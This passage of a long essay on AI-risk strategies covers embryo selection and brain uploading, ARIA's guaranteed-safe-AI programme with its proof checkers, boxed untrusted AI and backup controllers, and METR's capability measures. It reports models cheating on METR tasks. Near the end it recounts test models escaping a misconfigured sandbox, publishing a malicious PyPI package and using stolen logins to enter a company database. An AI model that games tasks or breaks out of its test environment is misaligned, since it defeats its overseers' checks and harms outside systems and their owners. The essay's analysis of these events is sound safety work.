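The real gain may be smaller. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* (2022) points out that some of a score's accuracy may come from links between genes and environment. Clever parents, for instance, may give their children both helpful variants and a home full of books. All their embryos would grow up in the same home, so that part of the score's accuracy can't help the parents choose between them. If that part made up half of the 12%, the best of ten embryos would gain 4 points.

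Some geneticists doubt that embryo selection is worth much even against disease. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, showed that the benefit depends heavily on whether parents pick the embryo with the lowest risk or merely discard the riskiest. A commentary on that work by Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021), *What's the use?*, concluded that screening embryos for traits influenced by many genes has few benefits. Picking the best of ten embryos is plainly inadequate for the pessimists' purposes, because a gain of six IQ points would make an average child only slightly above average.

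### Choosing chromosomes and repeating the choice

A laboratory could do much better if it could choose the parts of a genome separately. Each parent has 23 pairs of chromosomes and passes on one from each pair, more or less at random. By chance, about one embryo in 70 trillion would get the better chromosome from every pair in both parents.

If a laboratory could pick those chromosomes and assemble them in one cell, and all chromosomes matter equally, the resulting embryo would score about 3.8 standard deviations above the couple's average, compared with 1.1 for the best of ten ordinary embryos. With a score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ, that is a gain of about 20 IQ points over the couple's average.

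Repeating the selection would raise the score further. Technicians would get stem cells to go through meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm and reshuffles the DNA. They would keep the cells with the best scores, combine them, and start again. Each round would have the effect of a generation of selective breeding without anyone being born. Benson-Tilsen estimates that if somebody develops the necessary form of meiosis, this could raise the score by more than ten standard deviations for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work.

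The child's intelligence would rise by fewer standard deviations than the score, because the score predicts intelligence imperfectly. The conversion factor is √R², about 0.35 for a score that explains 12% of the variance in intelligence. Benson-Tilsen rounds this down to a third, so a gain of ten standard deviations in the score corresponds to a gain of 3.3 in intelligence, or 50 IQ points. A child of average parents would then have an expected IQ of 150, which roughly one person in 2,300 reaches naturally.

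His goal is higher than that: many people with an IQ of about 205, seven standard deviations above average, which would normally occur once in about a trillion births. With ten standard deviations of selection, average parents could have such a child only if the score explained about half of the differences in IQ, four times what it did in 2024, though very able parents would need less.

These calculations also assume that the effects of variants keep adding up far outside the observed range, and nobody has measured a person with an IQ of 205. *From Genotype to Phenotype* gives some support for this assumption, since traits that depend on many genes have a very large reserve of variation that selection can draw on.

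Benson-Tilsen raises a related worry. Evolution would probably have already spread any simple genetic change that made people smarter without drawbacks, so the remaining changes may have some. Some of these drawbacks may no longer matter. A brain that burned more energy would have been a serious problem in a famine, but not where food is plentiful.

He thinks the main obstacle is epigenetics, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. An embryo needs the right marks to develop normally, and scientists don't yet know how to restore them fully in a cell that has spent months in a dish.

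### Editing genes and copying brains

Gene editing changes variants directly instead of relying on chance to combine them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* thought that a few hundred edits to a single cell could produce someone smarter than anyone who has ever lived, provided researchers knew enough of the variants that cause differences in intelligence. That condition is demanding because editing a variant that is merely near a causal one achieves nothing. Selection can still work well with a score based on such variants, since it moves whole stretches of DNA at once.

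Editing genes in adult brains would produce results sooner than methods that require waiting for children to grow up. But the editing tools would have to reach billions of cells and can damage DNA, and many of the relevant genes have already had their effect in childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations in intelligence. That would still matter a good deal if the patient were already one of the world's best researchers.

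He is less hopeful about wiring brains to computers. Current implants make fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a large effect would probably take over a million. The electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from.

Uploading would require researchers to learn how neurons work, scan a brain in enough detail, simulate it, and then improve the simulation. They could run the copy faster than the original and test a change on one copy before making it to others. Benson-Tilsen nevertheless ranks uploading well below genetic methods. Scientists have some understanding of what a neuron does within a second but know little about the processes lasting more than about five seconds that thinking also requires.

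A project to copy human brains could do more harm by partly succeeding than by failing. Its researchers might learn enough to imitate parts of the brain, but not enough to copy a person, and this might give AI developers what they needed. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Nick Bostrom's book, notes that an AI based on only a few insights from the brain might be very unlike a human.

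### How long the plan would take

A child conceived now, after ordinary embryo selection, might finish a doctorate at 25, around 2052. If the epigenetic problem took another ten years to solve, the first child from repeated selection would do so in the early 2060s. A prodigy might finish several years earlier, but one would not be enough, because the plan in the book's supplement involves a large number of enhanced researchers who then work for years or decades.

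Mistakes in making genetic changes to embryos would also be slow to correct, because researchers who chose the wrong variants might not find out for a decade or more. Benson-Tilsen favours the method in *SFF's HSEE grant round* because he thinks it will probably work and would reduce disease, but he admits that it helps only future children and is harder to refine by repeated trials.

If the chance of superintelligence arriving is the same every year and the median timeline is nine years, there is a one in 16 chance that it takes at least 36 years. With a median of two years, the chance is about one in 260,000. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update also objected that there was too little time, since serious enhancement and uploading seemed many decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away. The commenter added that even much smarter people would think a million times more slowly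 than machines.

The book's supplement accepts the point about time and says that enhancement is not a plan for surviving the next few years and can't run alongside an AI race. The point about speed is weaker, because the enhanced researchers would be designing a safe AI during a halt and would not have to outthink an AI.

Smaller gains might come sooner, but supporters aim for large ones because, according to an *FAQ* on the subject, the hard part is having good reason to think that a method raises general intelligence at all. Once researchers have that, they can probably develop the method into a strong one.

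### Would smarter people recognise a false solution?

The supplement's main argument is that humans are not smart enough for their belief that they have solved alignment to be good evidence that they have. Alchemists sincerely thought they were close to making gold, but humanity could survive their mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity from rather little evidence, long before satellite clocks could have made the answer obvious. They think people one or two steps beyond him might notice their own wishful thinking and reach the point where the ideas they expect to work do work.

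The improvement would have to be very large. Suppose one proposed solution in a hundred is sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. Only 8% of the solutions they accept will be sound. To raise that share to 90%, they would have to accept only 0.1% of the unsound solutions instead of 10%.

It isn't clear that intelligence brings that kind of care. Muehlhauser cited research by the psychologist Keith Stanovich on how people with high IQs can still be irrational. The alchemists are also an awkward example, since Isaac Newton was one of them for decades. A supporter could reply that Newton had too little evidence about chemistry to know better, and that the plan calls for people smarter than he was. Even so, his case shows that a genius can transform one field and still be fooled in another.

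A better argument is that enhanced researchers might know when to stop. When a commenter asked Dai why people as clever as von Neumann should do much better than ordinary clever people, he answered that if even they couldn't build a safe AI without unacceptable risk, he would expect them to realise it and look for a less direct route, such as creating people smarter than themselves. They wouldn't have to solve the problem for this argument to hold, but they would still need good judgement.

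### Would they share human values?

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have the same kind of brain and emotions as anyone else, and the smartest people alive seem to have the same basic social motives as everyone else. People also have long practice at judging one another's characters, which they lack with AI. The enhanced researchers would need only modest gains in intelligence, so they would not have to stay sane while developing a vastly larger mind.

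This is a good reason to expect an enhanced person to be less alien than a trained AI, but it doesn't guarantee that she will be kind or want to work on reducing AI risk. One commenter on Dai's post observed that getting very smart people to do this work is an alignment problem too, since they might prefer to speed AI up or do something else.

Selecting for intelligence may also change other traits, because the same genetic variants can affect several, as the *Gattaca* review explains. Benson-Tilsen hopes to select for health and sanity at the same time, though that leaves less room to select for intelligence. He also concedes that the children can't consent, and that genetic changes to embryos are the most politically contentious of the methods.

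Uploading poses the greatest risk to values. The deep brain structures that matter most for values are more varied than the cortex and would take much more work to model. Researchers under pressure might reproduce reasoning first and patch the rest until the copy seemed to work. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks an upload is much more likely than a genetically enhanced child to end up with distorted values.

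### Could enhancement make things worse?

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, addresses Muehlhauser's old worry that more clever people would mean more people building dangerous AI. He asks whether making everyone less intelligent would lower the risk. If it wouldn't, he argues, raising intelligence could increase the risk only if today's level happened to be the safest possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But Muehlhauser had leaned towards the view that slower progress would help, and anyone who agrees with him could reply that lowering intelligence would indeed reduce the risk.

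He also argues that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, just as surgery takes more training than cutting someone open. Reckless developers can learn from their failures until a failure kills everyone, while people trying to make AI safe may have to get it right by thought alone. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety work more than reckless development.

Benson-Tilsen also expects abundance created by human ingenuity to weaken the case for AI, because there is less reason to gamble on a machine that might cure cancer if millions of geniuses are already working on it. He also thinks smarter AI researchers would see the danger sooner, but the record is against him on this point. The heads of the leading AI companies understood the warning about extinction well enough to sign a statement on it in 2023, but they had rivals and kept developing AI.

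In a January 2026 companion piece, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he listed every reason he could think of why enhancement might increase the risk and asked readers for any he had missed.

Enhancement could also concentrate power. If only a few people had access, they might escape everyone else's control. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a power grab is a reasonable worry. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen would make the technology widely available, so that the majority who don't want dangerous AI could keep up with the few who do.

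The two remedies conflict. Wide access to enhancement protects against a ruling clique but could speed up AI research everywhere, as Muehlhauser feared. Restricting enhancement to a small team of safety researchers avoids that risk but creates the clique. A strong, lasting halt to AI development would make wide access much safer, because enhanced people who wanted to build AI would not be allowed to. But if the halt collapsed just as the first enhanced generation grew up, wide access could be the worse choice.

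### New genetics, or less hope for everything else?

Between Yudkowsky's chapter and his change of mind, researchers learned to edit genes with CRISPR, and polygenic scores for intelligence went from practically useless to modestly informative.

But progress fell well short of what enthusiasts expected. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) suggested that within perhaps a decade, a genetic score might capture 60 to 70% of the variation in a trait like cognitive ability. Ten years later, Benson-Tilsen was using one that captured just over 12%. Anyone who had believed the 2014 forecast should have become less hopeful about enhancement, at least about how soon it would come.

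Yudkowsky's 2023 statement cites no genetic result. The example in the 2024 note was uploading, which polygenic scores do nothing to advance. Dai already preferred enhancement in 2011, before polygenic scores for intelligence were useful, solely because he doubted that ordinary humans could build a safe AI.

Shorter timelines can't explain the change either, because they hurt slow plans most. As an illustration, say enhancement takes 36 years and then has a 20% chance of leading to aligned AI, while direct research takes 20 years and has a 30% chance. With a median timeline of 30 years, direct research succeeds 19% of the time and enhancement 9%. With a median of nine years, those chances fall to 6% and about 1%.

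If researchers lose faith in direct alignment work and lower its estimated chance of success from 30% to 5%, it comes out almost level with human enhancement at nine years. If AI development is also halted for as long as necessary, enhancement leads by 20% to 5%, with no change in the assumptions about biology in either case.

This matches the order of events. Yudkowsky had lost most of his hope in technical work by late 2021, and in 2023 he began to campaign for a halt, which he had once thought impossible because it would require unanimous agreement. By then he had given up both of the assumptions behind his old ranking. He wrote both the chapter and the later statement, so the difference between them reflects a change in his own view.

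Some of the support from others rests partly on Yudkowsky's own judgment, so it is not fully independent evidence that he was right. Benson-Tilsen has thought about the biology in far more detail than Yudkowsky, but he gives "Partly, it's because Yudkowsky says so" as his first reason for expecting enhancement to reduce the risk.

The new genetics probably did more to change the choice of method. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have spoken to a number of biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches in the near term. This may be why their 2025 supplement concentrates on biotechnology rather than uploading, which they had mentioned the year before.

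## The rise and redirection of guaranteed safe AI

Yudkowsky and Soares hope for enhanced children, who would take decades to grow up, so their plan needs a long halt to AI development. Guaranteed safe AI was supposed to be quicker. Its supporters wanted to use very capable AI before anyone had learned to align it, relying on a mathematical proof about what the AI produced instead of trusting the AI to behave well.

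David Dalrymple turned to proofs because tests cover only a finite number of cases. In the original thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British research funder, he discussed two common ways of testing a model. Evaluators can ask it a fixed set of questions and count the unsafe answers, or skilled users can try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. If neither method reveals a fault, someone with a different prompt may still find one after release. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold for every plausible starting condition, even if there were infinitely many.

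### A power-grid controller with a proof

The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what will happen if the AI's output is used. A specification defines which outcomes count as safe and how much risk of an unsafe one is acceptable. A verifier accepts the output only if it comes with a proof, or a calculated bound on the risk, showing that it meets the specification in the world model.

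A much simplified example of a power grid shows how they fit together. The British grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz), and its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. In the example, an AI has designed a controller that steadies the frequency by charging and discharging a large battery.

- **World model:** each minute, changes in weather and demand push the frequency up or down by at most 0.1 Hz.
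- **Specification:** the frequency must stay within 0.5 Hz of its target.
- **Controller:** each minute, the battery cancels half of the current deviation.

The AI submits the following proof. If the frequency is within 0.2 Hz of the target, the battery reduces the deviation to at most 0.1 Hz. A new push adds at most 0.1 Hz, so a minute later the frequency is still within 0.2 Hz. A grid that starts in that range therefore always stays there, well inside the 0.5 Hz limit. The proof covers every possible sequence of such pushes, while a thousand simulated days would test only a thousand sequences.

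Checking this proof is much easier than finding it. The AI had to find the figure of 0.2, but the verifier only has to confirm some arithmetic. On a real grid with a neural network in control, finding a safe range might take an extremely capable AI. The verifier could still be simple enough for people to check by hand, and it would reject a false proof whoever wrote it.

MIRI's theorists had struggled with how an AI could prove that its own kind of reasoning is sound. Guaranteed safe AI avoids this problem because it relies on a separate checker that people vouch for.

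Few real dangers have a strict upper limit, so most specifications would use probabilities. Suppose the chance of a push larger than 0.1 Hz is at most one in ten billion in any minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of at least one such push in a year is at most about one in 19,000. The controller would then meet a specification that allowed one failure in 10,000 years.

### How each part can fail

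On 9 August 2019, a gas power station and an offshore wind farm dropped off the British grid almost together after a lightning strike. The operator had enough reserve to cover the loss of the largest single generator, but not the combined loss, and about a million customers lost power. A world model can also fail to account for combined losses. If two generators fail together and push the frequency in the example down by 0.45 Hz, a grid that was already 0.2 Hz low ends up 0.55 Hz low, outside the limit. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that such a push can't happen.

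The specification may also leave out something people care about. The controller could keep the frequency steady by disconnecting a town whenever demand rose, because the specification doesn't rule it out. ARIA's sample specification set a direct limit on harm by requiring a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI would harm anybody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

Comparing an AI's effects with what would happen if it did nothing stops it from being blamed for a storm, but this test could fail badly on a power grid. If the controller did nothing, a blackout might harm everybody, so nobody could count as harmed by the AI and even a reckless controller would pass. The people writing the specification would have to compare the AI with the grid's existing controller instead.

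A bug could make a verifier accept a false proof, though this is unlikely if the verifier is a small and carefully checked program. A more common problem would be that the AI can't find a proof for a safe controller, so nobody is allowed to use it. The program running on the battery might also differ from the one in the proof. As an optional goal, ARIA wanted a tool to turn a verified neural network into software that did exactly what the proof assumed.

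### Getting work out of an AI that nobody trusts

Dalrymple's full design used AI in two ways. In an April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA described assistants of roughly human ability or less, which would help experts write the world model and the specification. A much more advanced AI, unsafe to release, would work in a secure "box" and send out only the solution to a particular task and its proof. ARIA also wanted proof that the solution was unique, so that the AI would have less opportunity to hide something in its choice between correct answers.

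Sometimes the AI in control is too complicated for anyone to prove much about it. For these cases, Dalrymple's thesis proposed that engineers prove that a simple backup controller can always recover. Before each action, the verifier checks that the backup could still return the system to safety afterwards. If that check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

In the grid example, the battery controller that cancels half the deviation could be the backup for a cleverer AI that trades electricity. The verifier would allow an action that might let the frequency drift 0.4 Hz from the target, because the backup would reduce the deviation to at most 0.3 Hz after one minute and 0.25 Hz after two. The verifier would block an action that might let the frequency drift 0.6 Hz from the target. Nobody would need to understand how the trading AI made its decisions.

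Yudkowsky had already rejected a similar idea in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that a powerful AI could produce no output that humans could both check and then use to save the world. Dalrymple's design answers part of this objection by having a machine check the proof, however long it is, but people still have to judge whether the world model and specification are right. For a task large enough to save the world, both could be enormous, and AI assistants would have written much of them. A single gap in either, accidental or deliberate, could let a dangerous plan through.

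### Newcomers and old worriers

Dalrymple published an outline of the plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in December 2022. He wanted AI systems just short of human level to help build a detailed formal model of the world. People would decide together which outcomes they wanted. Developers would train a more powerful system and verify within the model that it avoided catastrophes.

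In September 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems*, subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". They hoped to extract what a neural network had learned and turn it into code that people could verify. They also proposed hardware that would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met the required rules.

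*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gave the approach its name in May 2024. Dalrymple, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote it with Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and several specialists in formal verification, the field of proving properties of computer systems. They graded possible versions of each part of the approach by strength. A specification, for example, could range from nothing to a full account of everything people might want. Developers could use the weaker versions while researchers worked on the stronger ones.

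By then Dalrymple had funding from ARIA. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported the launch of the agency's Safeguarded AI programme that April. ARIA planned to spend £59 million over four years, and its first funding call offered £3.5 million for work on the underlying mathematics.

There is little sign that earlier pessimists switched to the plan. Omohundro warned in 2008 that many kinds of advanced AI would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In 2014 he was already proposing to build up safety from formally proven systems, so guaranteed safe AI continued an approach he had long preferred. According to ARIA, Dalrymple had spent five years working out his own vision of mathematically assured AI.

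Vanessa Kosoy, whose theoretical work MIRI had praised in 2020, received money from the programme, but for her existing research agenda. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists that project as closed. Many of the other theory grants went to university experts in probability, verification and category theory, a branch of mathematics used to combine different kinds of model. MIRI's leaders chose to campaign for a halt while the plan was gaining support. Guaranteed safe AI rose mainly because new people and money entered the field, and hardly at all because known pessimists revised their rankings.

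### A limited halt with an income

A safe power grid would not protect anyone from a dangerous AI elsewhere. Dalrymple's larger hope was that successful demonstrations would persuade the leading AI powers to use their strongest systems only inside arrangements like this one. Those safeguarded systems would strengthen humanity's defences until rogue AI no longer posed an unacceptable danger, after which people could safely use superhuman AI more freely.

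ARIA's thesis included a simple game-theoretic model of that bargain. In the model, an agreement is stable if no country or company can gain by breaking it alone, which depends on how long the restrictions would last and how much money the safeguarded AI would earn in the meantime. Dalrymple aimed for restrictions lasting less than 15 years and safeguarded AI earning more than 5% of the value that unrestricted AI could produce.

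The plan therefore relied on something close to a limited halt. As with MIRI's treaty, the participants would have to give up powerful uses of AI and be able to check that others had done so. Dalrymple's version had the advantage of letting them earn money while they waited.

Without an agreement, the chance of having 15 years is 31% if the median timeline is nine years and about 0.6% if it is two, assuming the same constant yearly risk as in the earlier examples. Better proof tools might make an agreement more attractive, but they couldn't replace one.

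### What the critics got right

Andrew Dickson made a detailed case against the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published on LessWrong in August 2024. He argued that a proof is a deduction from stated rules, and that nobody has anything like a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, in his view, people could not measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much about an AI acting in the real world. He thought engineers had understood these limits for decades and was puzzled that leading advocates had mostly dismissed them.

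Supporters can reply that a world model can give a range of possibilities instead of an exact prediction, as long as the proof holds for all of them. In the grid example, the deviation stays within twice the size of the largest push. An engineer who isn't sure whether pushes reach 0.1 or 0.2 Hz can assume 0.2 and still prove that the controller is safe. The proof works for pushes of up to 0.25 Hz. Beyond that, the grid needs a stronger response, perhaps from a larger battery, so uncertainty about the world makes safety more expensive but not necessarily impossible.

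ARIA also chose problems to suit the method. It looked for fields where scientists already understood the individual parts and where small measurement errors would not ruin the predictions. Electricity grids and supply chains, for example, are difficult mainly because they have so many parts.

This works well for the grid controller, but poorly for the dangers that worried Dickson, such as AI-designed pathogens. To prove that a new DNA sequence was harmless, researchers would need a model of its effects on the human body. If they allowed for everything that biologists don't know, the verifier would probably reject nearly all sequences, including the useful ones. Rogue AI is even harder to guard against because a hostile AI, unlike bad weather, would search for the cases that a model has left out.

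Critics also doubt that anyone can write a specification of what people mean by "safe". Supporters reply that a narrow task doesn't require a complete theory of ethics. Engineers can list the ways a grid controller might injure people or cause blackouts, and ARIA funded work on how the people affected could settle disputes about acceptable risk. This reply doesn't cover open-ended work, such as helping to run a company or planning scientific research, where an AI could do harm in far more ways than anyone can list. Much of the value of advanced AI would come from such work.

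In the revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA's Nora Ammann wrote that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully.

Even a good world model can become out of date, so ARIA's answer was to keep comparing it with reality while the AI was running. If the model allows pushes of up to 0.1 Hz and the instruments record one of 0.15 Hz, operators know that the proof no longer applies and can switch to a more cautious controller. This helps when a change begins with small signs, but not when the first surprise is already a disaster, such as a sudden push of 0.45 Hz.

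Dickson also doubted that AI would improve such models much before it was too late. Proofs about software have since become far easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. But this success is only weak evidence about the models that Dickson considered hardest, because biologists could not write down all the rules a human body follows, as programmers do for software.

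An economic objection is that safeguarded AI takes extra work and can do less, so companies might use ordinary AI instead. ARIA took this seriously enough to devote one of the programme's three areas to showing that real organisations would adopt the safer version.

### Stopping the machine-learning phase

Another of the three areas was machine learning. In its April 2025 call, ARIA offered £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop AI that could write world models, reason consistently from them, verify safety and train controllers. Up to five teams would first share £1 million and spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

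The winner would also have needed unusually strong security and governance, because a method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also work for harmful ones. ARIA expected the organisation to protect its techniques from theft and to decide carefully what to publish.

Proposals for the £18 million were due by 1 October 2025. As the deadline approached, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would more likely than not choose nobody. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November, he recalled the technology officer's reply: "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

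He expected commercial AI to do much of the winner's job soon because the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he had predicted. METR's tests showed the same pattern. ARIA marks the area as cancelled in its list of past calls.

Dalrymple gave this explanation after the decision, but earlier documents support it. In the April call, ARIA asked applicants to predict how much general progress in AI would improve their results during the project, and warned that it might fund no team if it had confidence in none of them. ARIA's programmes are also meant to produce things that would be unlikely to happen without its help. Once Dalrymple expected AI companies to do this work anyway, spending £18 million on it no longer met that standard.

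### From power grids to cybersecurity

The applications area lasted a little longer. Nine teams took part in its first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). *March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) listed the drug company AstraZeneca and several universities among the organisations involved. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

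ARIA had planned to narrow these down to two to four fields in July 2026 and have working products or real trials by the end of 2027. Early in 2026 it dropped the second phase for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls or manages physical operations. Existing projects would run to their scheduled end, and ARIA would consider extending a few that had done exceptionally well.

ARIA's reason differed from the one Dalrymple had given in November. ARIA wrote that AI had advanced faster than it expected, "falsifying the hypothesis" that the public might not get open access to high-risk dual-use AI, which can serve harmful as well as useful purposes. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a way of giving people access to AI that was much safer than an ordinary chat service. If people can get dangerous AI openly, a safer service reduces the danger much less.

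The failed hypothesis was about how the world would handle powerful AI, not whether engineers can prove that a grid controller is safe. ARIA did not report that the first-phase projects had shown they couldn't. Dickson's objections may be right, but ARIA did not give them as its reason for changing course.

But "falsifying" is a little too strong, because the main text of the 2024 thesis did not present the hypothesis as a prediction with a date or a test. Dalrymple's plan for international agreement clearly needed something like this hypothesis, but outsiders can't check what evidence ARIA had decided in advance would disprove it.

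Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. Her May 2026 thesis made the change of strategy official and redirected the £18 million from machine learning to mathematical tools. In it, she also judged that countries had become less likely to agree in time to use AI only through gatekeepers, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

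Cybersecurity came first. ARIA argued in its May 2026 call that AI was making attacks cheaper and that defenders would always be behind if they patched one flaw at a time. If engineers prove that a program can't behave in unintended ways, they can remove whole classes of flaws at once. An American military research programme called HACMS had already shown that software secured this way, including some on a crewed helicopter, could withstand expert attackers.

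The obstacle to verifying software had been the amount of work. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, or roughly one line per person per day. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA asked whether AI could speed up verification enough to allow an effort on the scale of the one that fixed the Year 2000 bug.

ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. They range from software for containing AI agents to the protection of code on millions of Android devices. The call set out an eight-week cycle in which a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, independent attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing its next target. If the first projects started on 1 September as planned, they have completed only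 one cycle, so it is too early to judge them.

The method suits software better than biology because people designed the rules a chip follows. But manufacturers often describe those rules in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, some of it ambiguous. ARIA also acknowledged that specifications may be incomplete and that assumptions can fail once a system is in use. Critics had raised much the same problems about physical systems, and ARIA hired attackers to test software that already had a proof because of these problems.

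The new aim is also narrower. ARIA estimated that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on code. The rest comes from methods such as tricking employees or tampering with suppliers, which no proof about a program can prevent.

### What ARIA gave up and what it kept

| Part of the plan | Aim in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical language and proof checker | Tools for modelling and verifying physical systems under AI control | Kept, with more money, and extended to software, hardware and scientific models |
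| Specialised AI to use those tools | £18 million for one organisation | Cancelled, because ARIA expects commercial models to do the job |
| Demonstrations | Working products in two to four physical fields | Second phase dropped in favour of eight cybersecurity projects |
| The most powerful AI | An international consensus on using it only through gatekeepers | No longer the programme's strategy |

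The last row matters most to a pessimist. In 2024 the tools were a step towards controlling superhuman AI everywhere. By 2026 they were mainly a way to make particular programs and systems more reliable in a world where others would use powerful AI without such controls. Better defences could still reduce or delay the damage from a hostile AI, but they would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. A proof that a firewall works also does not show what such a system would try next.

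Ammann still lists physical applications in energy, transport and medical devices as later targets for ARIA, whose programme runs until the end of 2027. But she presents them as separate uses of the tools, no longer as evidence meant to persuade the leading powers to adopt a common way of restricting AI.

The programme's attitude to AI companies also differs sharply from MIRI's in 2018, when MIRI kept its research private for fear of helping others build powerful AI. Dalrymple wants the companies to train their models on ARIA's open-source tools. He expects this to make the models better at writing proofs, which would make the tools more useful. A proof checker is also harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a program has to be correct in every case, not only the ones somebody thought to test. Pessimists could reply that ARIA would also be helping to make the models more capable.

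The revised plan also depends more on mainstream alignment. The original design allowed for an AI so untrustworthy that it had to stay in a box. Ammann still opposes trusting AI agents blindly, but she accepts that their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Her list of open questions for the programme includes whether it should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Someone who expects alignment to fail before then has less reason to back this version than the one Dalrymple proposed in 2022.

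## What AI systems did, and the opposite conclusions drawn from it

ARIA's revised programme relies more than its first version did on AI models behaving reasonably well. David Dalrymple went further in two written conversations early in 2026, arguing that the best language models had come to understand what goodness is and that improving them would probably make them morally better as well as smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares, judging the same kind of models, still wanted to shut the companies down.

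### Longer tasks

METR measures an AI's ability by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to the AI. The AI's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in 50% of attempts. A model that completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks has a time horizon of eight hours, however fast it works.

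When METR introduced this measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour and had been doubling roughly every seven months. A year later, the best horizon was over two days, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary of a METR report. By then METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models properly, so two days is a minimum.

Time horizons are useful evidence about how soon AI might take over research work, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the tasks have clear goals and nobody is trying to stop the AI from reaching them. They also don't measure what an AI will do with its ability. METR's tests gave a hint of that, since the AI had cheated in 16% of the successes on hard tasks.

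The estimate that led forecasters to shorten their timelines in November is harder to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Even people who could see all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

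The pessimists and Dalrymple did at least both raise their estimates of what AI systems could do. GPT-4 alarmed some of MIRI's staff in 2023, and Dalrymple cancelled his specialised AI project in 2025 because commercial models kept beating his predictions.

### Cheaper proofs

In 2026 AI systems also solved major open problems in mathematics, and computer programs checked the proofs. This raises the question of whether AI could now do the theoretical work that MIRI gave up on as too slow.

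The answer depends on how much of that work is proving things. Before Garrabrant's team could prove anything about logical inductors, they had to invent the standard a program must meet to count as one. A computer can check a proof that a program meets this standard, but not whether the standard is the right one for making an AI safe. Soares uses "deconfusion" mostly to mean finding such standards.

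Suppose that a theory programme needs 20 years, 15 to find the right concepts and five to prove theorems, and that the median timeline is two years. Without AI, the programme has a 0.1% chance of getting the time it needs. If AI makes the proofs instant, the chance rises to only 0.6%. If AI also makes the search for concepts ten times faster, the programme needs 18 months and has a 59% chance of getting that long. Even if the finished theory has only a 5% chance of working, the programme would then succeed about 3% of the time, putting it back ahead of the halt in the earlier example.

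Yudkowsky and Soares reject this hope in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that an AI able to solve a deep problem that the best human researchers have failed to solve must already be clever enough to be dangerous. They add that people have no correct answers to use in training an AI to do alignment research, and no way to check whether its proposals are safe.

The new proofs weaken the first argument. Without overpowering anyone, AI systems have solved deep problems that the best human mathematicians had been unable to solve. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that aligning a mind requires understanding minds and strategy, and that this understanding is more dangerous than mathematical skill. Their argument about checking is stronger, because mathematicians had stated the open problems precisely before any AI solved them, and nobody has stated the alignment problem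 that precisely.

### Break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machine. The models were told there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

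The incident that worried Anthropic most involved the model Claude Mythos 5. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, found none, and used a free email service instead to open an account on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It then published a malicious package there, which fifteen systems installed. Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

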